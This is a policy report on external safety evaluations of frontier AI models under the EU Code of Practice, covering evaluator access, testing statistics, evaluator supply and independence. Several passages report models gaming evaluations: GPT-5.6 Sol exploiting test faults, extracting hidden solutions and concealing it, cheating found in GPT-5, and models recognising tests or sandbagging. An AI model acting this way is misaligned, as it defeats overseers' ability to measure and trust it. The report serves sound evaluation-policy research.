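Only xAI clearly reported giving evaluators four weeks, the length in the Code's example, though Google DeepMind may have done so too. The companies with the longest periods did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot check the figures with them. The table shows the best terms that any evaluator got, and others may have had much worse terms. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

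GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the EU duties began in August 2025 but before the AI Office could enforce them. A one-week evaluation can meet the Code's requirements, since the right length depends on the method and how new it is. An evaluator who reruns an established set of biology questions may need only a few days. But a week seems too short to look for deception and self-preservation, as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, because these are much harder to test with a fixed list of questions.

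Access to chains of thought has improved some evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything could make METR's results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although METR had to take them on trust.

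METR had broadly similar access a year later. For GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chains of thought, a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers about key safety claims. METR still could not reliably estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. Sol had exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Deeper access to the model would not have fixed the test.

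Brundage and colleagues describe more ordinary obstacles. A connection may fail after hours of testing, or a very large model may respond so slowly that the test times out. Low query limits can make a thorough test impossible. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. The evaluator often cannot check which version answered. Developers may cause these problems unintentionally, but all of them use up testing time.

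Government institutes have received better terms on some points. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, details of how the filters worked, and lists of known weaknesses. Companies can therefore share sensitive material with outsiders when they choose to. Private evaluators may have weaker security than a government body, but the Code requires them to have appropriate protection.

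### What a clean result can show

An evaluator can disprove the claim that a model never explains a dangerous procedure by getting it to do so once. Failed attempts support the claim much less conclusively, and how much they support it depends on the number of trials.

If the evaluator sends 300 different requests for help with a pathogen and the model refuses them all, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the model would answer no more than about 1% of such requests. This assumes that the trials are independent. If the true share of such requests that the model would answer is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%.

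The same calculation works for any number of trials, *n*. The evaluator solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a model that fails once in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
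| 300 | About 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 5% |

Whether a 1% limit is good enough depends on how many dangerous requests the model receives and what they concern. If it receives a million a year, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 dangerous answers, while a rate of one in 10,000 means 100. Even 100 might be far too many if the answers concern a pathogen.

Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, so it depends on how many queries the developer allows. Google DeepMind and xAI capped evaluators' queries, though at higher limits than the public's. At 1,000 trials a day, the test would take 30 days, longer than the four weeks in the Code's example. If each trial is a long task for an AI agent and costs $5, the test would cost $150,000. An evaluator with a week and a small budget can't show that the rate is that low by counting refusals.

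Charnock and colleagues note that grey-box access can partly make up for a short evaluation. If the evaluator can see the probability that the model gives to each possible output, a single query may reveal a one-in-10,000 chance of a particular short answer. The method works less well for long answers, because a model could word the same dangerous instructions in countless ways.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble those the model will get in use. Real tests often break these assumptions. Three hundred rewordings of one question may amount to only a few independent trials, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A determined attacker keeps looking for the one approach that works and then repeats it, rather than sending requests at random. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how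 well the safeguards withstand an attack.

Evaluators sometimes say they can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the model did not outperform the best public models on METR's tasks, but METR could not confidently rule out greater abilities. An evaluator under the Code could reach the same conclusion. If the developer then reported "no dangerous capability found", that would accurately describe the test, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model has no dangerous capabilities.

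### Models that recognise a test

More trials help only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect signs of evaluation and behave differently as a result. A test may look artificial, for example, because its scenario is too neat or its stakes are implausibly high. A model that detects this might refuse a request it would otherwise accept, or perform worse than it can.

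Suppose a model recognises 90% of an evaluator's 300 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 tests show how it behaves in ordinary use. If it doesn't fail any of them, the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is 3/30, or 10%, rather than 3/300, or 1%. The evaluator doesn't know which 30 they were, or that there were only 30. If the model recognises every test, even 30,000 tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

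Black-box results are especially vulnerable, because a safe model and a model that behaves well only because it is being tested can give the same answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but that might have been partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them more realistic, which takes time and often requires details of how customers use the model. They can also read the model's chains of thought for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are evidence of a problem, but their absence is weaker evidence of safety, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

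Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need access to the model's internals. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope and describe it as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe. The second description is unfair to good uplift studies, which don't ask the model to assess itself. But their argument is strong for tendencies such as deceiving users, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

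White-box methods are not yet reliable enough to be conclusive. In the sandbagging experiment, a tool that checked the models' activations for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model. It also flagged models that behaved oddly but were not sandbagging, and the investigators found its results hard to trust. An evaluator could reasonably treat such a flag as a reason to investigate further.

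### The developers' case for limits

Developers have serious reasons not to give outsiders everything in Appendix 3.4, the most important being the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its internal design, and that gradients and activations could reveal still more. A helpful-only model or an evaluator's list of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry one company's methods to another, even without copying files.

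The usual answer is to let evaluators use sensitive material without taking it away. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and accept queries through a controlled connection. Tlaie and Farrell describe a form of this called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model's internals but can't copy its parameters. Other fields commonly protect sensitive material with temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor opens, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors of very large online platforms already get access to source code and relevant data.

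Some of the privacy technology used for these protections is still too slow for very large models, and some of it requires every party to be online at once. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible in early 2025. Embedded assessment goes further and gives outsiders nearly the same access as employees.

The Code's security rules also conflict with thorough testing. To prevent theft, Appendix 4.3 has signatories harden the connections to unreleased models, such as by limiting the rate of output, and restrict how many people can bypass those protections. An evaluator who needs to run 30,000 trials would want looser limits. Appendix 3.5 gives priority to only one security rule, the background checks on people who might reach unreleased parameters. A developer would therefore struggle to use the rest of the security appendix to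 justify poor access in general. The developer could still require vetting and set a rate limit high enough for the planned tests.

The risk of leaks is a strong argument against giving evaluators access to gradients, which few have yet shown they can use well, but a weak one against sharing a system prompt or a summary of past test results. For fine-tuning, the argument's strength depends on what the developer already sells. Customers have been able to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, and a developer that sells this access can't easily call it too dangerous for a vetted evaluator. Evaluators would want fewer restrictions than customers get, so some extra risk remains.

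The next objection is that external evaluations take up staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, and the engineers who can do this are often busy preparing the same release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using a shared standard, such as AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that the two sides don't negotiate every term from the beginning. This should reduce the staff time needed for the second and third evaluations, though it will help less with the first.

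Release schedules are harder to deal with. Four weeks is a long time if competitors launch new models every few months. The model may also change during those weeks, so the evaluators might spend most of their time on a version that the company never releases. The developer can reduce both problems by starting the evaluation earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions as well as the final candidates. An evaluator can build and debug the tests on an early version, then rerun the important ones on the final model in a few days. If the late changes are large, which the developer is best placed to judge, the evaluator will need more time.

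A developer that can't provide everything at once should start with a helpful-only version of the model, complete chains of thought, control over the format of inputs, and the results of earlier tests, because these have the best evidence behind them and are the easiest to protect. Fine-tuning and relevant samples of the training data should come next, because they made the clearest difference in the experiments with planted faults. Activations and gradients can wait until an evaluator has a specific method that needs them. A week is enough to rerun existing tests, but an evaluator who has to design new ones should get the full 20 business days.

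## Whether there are enough qualified evaluators

Evaluators can do little with access to a model unless they have the skills to test it. For example, fine-tuning a model to recover hidden knowledge of pathogens requires an engineer who can train the model and a biologist who can recognise a correct answer. Few organisations have both, and those that do may be busy when a developer needs them.

### What "adequately qualified" means

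Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and to agree to confidentiality. It names no security standard. Appendix 3.4 of the official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives examples of what counts as expertise. A member of an evaluation team might have a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience. Having designed an evaluation method for the risk also counts, if the method is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used. Three years of work in a directly relevant field also count, as does equivalent experience if the field is very new. The team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a virologist who has never tested a model could join a team for the pathogen test but could not do the test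 alone.

Many people have a doctorate or three years of relevant work, but far fewer have experience in evaluating models. Evaluators often gain that experience under confidentiality agreements, so they can't easily show it to anyone else. The AI Office recognises this problem. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for a workshop on embedded assessment, asks how to take such non-public work into account.

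### The size of the field

The AI Office's Network of Evaluators is the closest thing to a list of European evaluators. It includes research institutions, businesses and public bodies, according to the European Commission's *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, a Danish notice for a workshop in April 2025. More than 70 organisations had attended an earlier workshop in December 2024. The Network is a poor measure of capacity because members did not have to pass a test. Anyone who attended either workshop could join by giving consent, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) of 12 June.

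A smaller number comes from the AI Office's July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications. The Office selected 20 organisations and 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Applicants could qualify by having tested models or by having written prominently on the subject, so some of the 20 may never have run an evaluation. Other organisations may have missed the call, which was open for only nine days. Probably far fewer than 20 organisations can fully evaluate any one of the Code's risks.

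Many of the best-known evaluators are American, including METR, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio. Apollo Research began in London, and Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test models. Evaluators don't have to be in the EU to work under the Code, so their location affects Europe's control over the tests more than the supply of them.

Individual projects give some idea of how many people the work needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Their task is much broader than a typical pre-release test.

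A rough calculation shows how many evaluators the Code might require. Suppose that ten developers, the midpoint of the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15, each release two flagship models a year, and that every model needs outside evaluation for all four of the Code's named risks. That makes 80 evaluations a year. The work would occupy about 40 people full time if each evaluation takes six people four weeks, and about 160 if it takes them four months.

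Neither figure is large for an industry of this size. A specialist in pathogens also can't fill in for a specialist in hacking, and competitors often launch models within weeks of each other. A group that could handle six evaluations spread over a year may have to turn down three if all six arrive in October.

### Who pays for it

Much of the money comes from donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the nonprofit received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. Goodfire is a company, and its investors in April 2025 included Anthropic, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

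In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, also examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the same people appear at several of them. For instance, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. These links raise questions about independence and also affect capacity. If a few donors changed their priorities, several evaluators could shrink at once. Organisations that share funders and staff also offer less variety than the same number of unconnected ones.

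### Taking part and being in charge

A count of organisations also doesn't show how little control some of them have over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access is the terms on which evaluators get those resources, and adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. Independence is the ability to choose targets, publish findings and continue the work without someone else's approval.

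Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority were at most partly independent. To test whether scarce resources in Africa alone explained this, they also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes, most from rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published records don't show it running a model.

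Twelve projects is a small sample, and Kenya may be able to do more than the records show, but the framework is still useful for judging the pool of European evaluators. Adan and colleagues give the EU AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed. A European laboratory might design excellent tests but rely on a developer's free computing credits, and the developer could leave it unable to run them by withdrawing the credits. A count of evaluators would include both organisations, even though each would need someone else's help to challenge a developer.

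### Coverage of the four risks

Outside expertise is unevenly spread across the risks that signatories must always consider.

| Risk | Outsiders with relevant experience | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | SecureBio for biology; government institutes | People outside government with knowledge of nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | Agreed test methods |
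| Cyber offence | Government institutes; commercial security firms | Security testers who can also draw out a model's full ability |
| Harmful manipulation | University researchers; Transluce in part | Teams that can run large experiments on unreleased models |

The most visible group of specialists works on loss of control. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four outside assessors in November 2026, all of whom will work on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards or monitoring. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asks companies to use several organisations, each with deep expertise, across a range of risks. OpenAI's first choices meet the request for several organisations better than the request for a range of risks.

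Evaluators of cyber offence can be recruited from a large existing profession, because companies have long paid outsiders to break into their systems. Those testers know what a serious attack looks like and can often check a result by running the code. Government institutes have a clear advantage in evaluating nuclear weapons risks, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a private evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous.

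Harmful manipulation is probably the area with the fewest qualified evaluators. Under the Code, it means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly through long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. A realistic test needs hundreds of participants, approval from an ethics board and a follow-up to see whether the effect lasts. Four weeks may not be enough to recruit the participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests that includes manipulation, but the review covers how models behave towards their users, not whether someone could use a model to sway an electorate.

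Social scientists who study persuasion know how to run such experiments, but they usually lack experience with unreleased models and the security to handle them. The shortage is therefore mostly of teams that have all three. The regulator and the companies are also still working on harmful manipulation. It was a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Commission discusses the Code with signatories, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

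### How a shortage can sustain itself

A developer may go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and fails to appoint one. A search is more likely to fail when there are few evaluators, and each failed search deprives evaluators of work that could have helped the field grow.

Suppose only two groups can test for manipulation, and both are busy for the next six months. The developer publishes a call, gets no qualified applicants, widens its safety margin a little and launches on schedule. The two groups lose nothing, since they had no time for the job, but a third group, perhaps some university psychologists, misses a chance to learn the work. They need experience evaluating models to qualify, and the developer had no reason to help them get it.

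Unmet demand normally raises prices and attracts new suppliers. The exception weakens this effect, because a developer that can't find an evaluator for €200,000 can launch without one instead of offering €400,000, as long as it applies a safety margin, whose size it chooses.

The field has nevertheless grown in some areas. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Developers that want outside scrutiny, or want to be seen to have it, will hire evaluators even when they could avoid it. The vicious circle is therefore most plausible for manipulation, where evaluators are few and the tests are slow and expensive.

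### Ways to enlarge the field

The duty to use outsiders is supposed to create demand for evaluators. Soder and Oueslati argue that a larger market would particularly help smaller developers, which can't hire a cybersecurity expert, a social scientist and a disinformation specialist. They cite a forecast that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. The Code would account for very little of that. If each of the 80 evaluations in the earlier example cost $500,000, the total would be $40 million a year. That could support a small profession, but only if the AI Office stops developers from using the exception whenever an evaluator is expensive.

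Public money could pay for work that no single developer wants to fund, such as training new evaluators and building tests before they are needed. Soder and Oueslati suggest grants and competitions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US body that would collect fees from developers who opt in and use them to support accredited auditors. But the developers least interested in scrutiny can decline to pay an opt-in fee.

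Accreditation would help a developer find evaluators and help the AI Office check whether it had made a real effort to find them. Brundage and colleagues recommend several tiers of certification, with endorsements for particular specialties. With a list of everyone endorsed to test for manipulation, the Office could ask whether the developer had contacted them. But a demanding scheme could reduce the supply by excluding newcomers, who would still be unable to get the experience they need to qualify. A provisional tier for groups working under an accredited partner would avoid this. Brundage and colleagues also support consortia, which could pair the university psychologists with an established evaluator that has the security and technical skill. This looks like the quickest way to address the shortage of evaluators for manipulation.

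Under the Code, smaller signatories may contact the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. The Office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to. It could introduce a small developer to evaluators at little expense, but paying for the tests would use money it may need for its own work.

Government institutes could do some of the evaluations. They don't depend on a developer's fees, and some have access to secret information. Soder and Oueslati point to the British, American and French institutes as models. But an institute chooses its own priorities and may not be available when a developer wants to launch a model.

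The Commission can also evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which have applied since 10 August 2026. These evaluations are an enforcement tool and don't replace the tests a signatory must arrange.

All these proposals depend on hiring the same people. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised Britain's institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay for government jobs. When a public body hires researchers from a nonprofit evaluator, the total capacity for independent evaluation doesn't increase. Hiring them from a developer does increase it, but they may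 then have to assess a company they recently worked for.

### When the only expert has worked for the developer

Suppose only one available group can run a credible test of large-scale manipulation, and its leader was a paid consultant to the developer on that risk until eight months ago. The developer could appoint the group or report that its search for an evaluator had failed.

Overlaps like this already occur. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, was listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues that standard conflict-of-interest rules would have required disclosure or recusal in such cases, though the examples don't show that anyone softened a finding.

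The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. Consulting work that has ended doesn't by itself create dependence, and the definition sets no waiting period. It also mentions suitable conflict-of-interest policies, so the group would need a plan for dealing with its leader's past work. If the group had one, the developer could probably appoint it.

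A long waiting period would be hard to apply in such a young field. The scientific journal PNAS has a disclosure rule that covers interests from the previous 48 months. A waiting period of the same length would reach back to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, and would exclude almost anyone who had worked for the developer since then.

The kind of work the leader did for the developer matters more than when they did it. Someone who designed the developer's manipulation test shouldn't judge whether that test was good enough. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations under which panel members with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote. The group could adapt this rule by letting its leader help design the experiment while colleagues without ties score the results and write the conclusions. If the group is too small for that, a second organisation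 could do the scoring.

On those terms the developer should appoint the group, disclose the consultancy in its Model Report and keep some of the extra safety margin that a failed search would have required. The AI Office could then check the methods and transcripts for bias, whereas a failed search would leave it no outside test to examine. The old consultancy fee has already been paid and doesn't depend on the test result, but a future job or contract might. If the leader is still discussing either with the developer, they should end the talks or leave the evaluation to others.

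## Independence from the developer

A developer can influence an evaluator even if it has never employed the evaluator's staff. It may supply most of the evaluator's income, approve the report before publication, or decide whether to invite the evaluator back for the next model. An evaluator without one of these ties may still have the others.

### Five kinds of independence

| Kind | What the evaluator needs | How it could fail in the pathogen test |
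|---|---|---|
| Financial | Income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer | The developer supplies most of the evaluator's revenue. |
| Managerial | Owners and directors whom the developer doesn't control | One of the developer's executives sits on the evaluator's board. |
| Operational | Control over the tests and over the staff and computers that run them | The developer picks the biology questions and runs them itself. |
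| Editorial | Freedom to reach a conclusion and publish it | The developer's lawyers delete the finding that the model helps beginners. |
| Future access | Confidence that a critical report won't cost it the next evaluation | The developer quietly picks someone else for its next model. |

The Code's only test of an evaluator's independence is in its glossary, not in Appendix 3.5. The glossary definition rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, as well as developer control over the evaluator's conclusions.

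The glossary's definition doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from the developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. A contract worth 2% of its income would hardly make it dependent, while one worth 60% plainly would. The definition also covers only part of editorial independence, because an evaluator could reach its conclusion freely and still need the developer's permission to publish it.

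The definition doesn't mention future access. Every outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so if needing access to the developer's next model counted as operational dependence, no outside evaluator would qualify as independent.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "independence" in a different sense when it writes that outside assessments can add "methodological independence". It means that a second team uses methods the developer didn't design. Even an evaluator that gets all its income from the developer can do this, but different methods help much less if the evaluator finds a problem and chooses to play it down.

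### How pressure builds

A developer doesn't have to threaten an evaluator to influence it. The pressure can come from a series of ordinary business decisions:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator, perhaps from several candidates whose past reports it has read.
2. It negotiates the scope, the timetable, the depth of access and the rules on publication.
3. The evaluator tests the model and has to make judgement calls. For example, it must decide whether an answer that leaves out one laboratory step counts as real help with a pathogen.
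4. The developer comments on the draft report.
5. A few months later the developer has a new model and chooses an evaluator again.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

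An evaluator paid by the developer can lose future income by writing a critical report. Suppose the developer pays $500,000 for each evaluation. After a friendly report, the evaluator has a 90% chance of getting another contract, and the same chance after each later one. It can then expect nine more contracts on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If a critical report lowers each of those chances to 60%, the evaluator can expect only 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The critical report therefore costs it an average of 7.5 contracts, or $3.75 million.

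A ban on fees that depend on the result, such as the one in Illinois, would not remove this pressure, because the fee for the current job is the same in both cases. Working for free would not remove it either. An unpaid evaluator would lose no money, but it would test 7.5 fewer models, and an organisation that exists to test the most advanced models may care about that just as much.

Developers also have a reason not to punish criticism, because a favourable report from a compliant evaluator has little credibility. In April 2025, METR said publicly that it had had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI still had METR test GPT-5 that summer and shared more information than before. One case can't rule out milder pressure, though, because outsiders don't see when an evaluator softens its wording or a developer decides not to invite an evaluator.

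### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office is trying to turn the glossary's definition into criteria it can apply. It presented a proposal at an expert workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. According to the European Commission, the Office wants to develop and communicate a system, or parts of one, for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, a standard that closely follows the glossary.

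The experts responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report, which gives its current views. These may change as the field develops.

The definition of financial independence is likely to cause disagreement, because much of evaluators' funding is indirect. A fee from OpenAI is easy to classify, but a donation from an OpenAI employee who owns shares in the company is harder, as is a grant from a foundation whose founder invested in a competitor. A narrow criterion would miss most of these ties, while a broad one might disqualify many of the best-known evaluators.

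Independence comes in degrees, so scores have an advantage over a simple pass or fail. But the result depends on how the Office combines them. An evaluator that gets 9 out of 10 for each of qualifications, management independence and operational independence, but 2 for financial independence, would still average 7.25, even though the developer may provide most of its income. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent strong qualifications from offsetting a lack of independence.

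Strict scoring for independence could lead to fewer outside tests. If it left only one group eligible to test for harmful manipulation, more developers could use the exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The Office could reduce this risk by accepting some evaluators with a known tie to the developer, provided they disclose it and keep the affected staff from helping to write the conclusions.

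### How other EU bodies handle conflicts of interest

The scoring system applies to evaluators that developers engage under the Code. The European Commission excluded two other groups from the workshop: the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act and the experts it may appoint to evaluate a model. The separate rules for those groups show how much more precise the Code could be.

Risto Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, compares the Commission's draft rules for the experts it appoints with those of two older EU agencies, and finds the draft narrower and weaker. Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* contains the relevant rule for the scientific panel.

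| Experts | Rule on ties with industry |
|---|---|
| AI Act scientific panel | No employment or contract with an AI developer during the term of office; experts declare their interests |
| Commission-appointed evaluators (draft of March 2026) | The Commission takes into account shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts from the previous 12 months |
| European Medicines Agency | Restrictions on experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years; the rules also cover consulting and advisory roles, even unpaid ones |
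| European Food Safety Authority | Experts declare jobs, investments, consulting, research funding and other interests from the previous five years |

Both agencies publish their experts' declarations. The March draft did not require a declaration, and it focused on contracts and left out research funding, advisory board seats and computing access. Leaving out computing access matters a lot in AI, where free computing credits can be worth as much to an evaluator as a grant.

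Uuk suggests phasing in the rules rather than simply copying the medicines agency, because AI has far fewer experts and experience inside a developer can make someone a better evaluator. Until 2 August 2028, people could move straight from a developer to evaluating models for the Commission, as long as they had no current ties. After that date, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties from the two years before those 12 months would count only if they were with the developer whose model the expert was going to test, and even then they would not necessarily disqualify the expert.

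Under these rules, the manipulation expert who had consulted for the developer eight months earlier could take part in 2027 but not in 2029. This seems a sensible compromise if the field grows as Uuk hopes. If only two groups are still qualified to evaluate manipulation in 2028, the stricter rule would exclude expertise that nobody else could supply.

Uuk also wants experts to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a developer. This rule would apply from the beginning and would address the hope of a future job, which rules about the past don't address. But some researchers will avoid evaluation work if it closes off the best-paid jobs in their field for a year. An employer could compensate them, though a small nonprofit would struggle to afford a year's salary.

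### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence about auditors' independence comes from a two-year trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

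The economists worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- **Random assignment.** The factory no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to the factory to repeat a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
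- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by chance.

Auditors under the new arrangements were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, evidently in response to the more honest reports, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

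Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on factories in the reformed group. Their behaviour depended on who had chosen them, who was paying and whether anyone would check, which suggests that hiring people of good character would not be enough to solve the problem.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them caused most of the improvement. The common pool also paid auditors more than many factories had, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors having enough money to do the job properly.

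### What carries over to AI

The old system in Gujarat had the same basic structure as the Code, in which the company under scrutiny picks the outsider and usually sets the terms. The result gives the AI Office good reason to examine that structure as well as evaluators' written policies.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Factory auditors did cheap, routine work that almost nobody read, and many evidently saw little risk in inventing a number. AI evaluators often publish under their own names and depend on their scientific reputation. A biased AI evaluation is more likely to involve an easy test or a generous interpretation than a false measurement.

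Back-checks are best at catching false measurements. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the two readings. In AI, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. If the evaluator had misreported five results, the second team would have a 67% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). But if the evaluator had chosen 100 easy questions and reported the score accurately, every back-check would match it. To find that problem, the second team would have to design harder questions, which costs almost as much as another evaluation.

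Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators than with the pollution auditors, because the auditors all did roughly the same job and AI evaluators specialise. A draw needs at least two groups qualified to assess the same risk, but even with two, it would stop the developer from always choosing the friendlier one. The AI Office could start with cyber offence, which has many commercial security firms, and use its scores to decide who enters the draw.

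Central payment looks easier to copy. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a pooled industry fund that would pay for assessments. The short essay *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. With such a fund, an evaluator's income would depend less on satisfying any one developer. The fund would still be vulnerable if contributions were voluntary, because a developer that provided 40% of the money could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would avoid this, but the Code can't impose one.

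None of these measures would guarantee future access. A developer could accept a randomly chosen evaluator, pay into the fund, and still give the evaluator slow connections and incomplete answers. The AI Office would also have to enforce the Code's rules on access.

### Audits of large online platforms

EU law already requires some companies to pay for their own independent audits. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo one every year. The auditors check compliance with the Act, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

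The article allows the platform to pay its auditor but restricts their relationship. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after it. The fee may not depend on the result. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

These rules are much clearer than the Code's glossary, and the AI Office could adopt most of them. The ban on related services would stop an evaluator from advising a developer on its biology safeguards and then judging them three months later. The ten-year limit would have very little effect in AI, since OpenAI released its first GPT model less than ten years ago.

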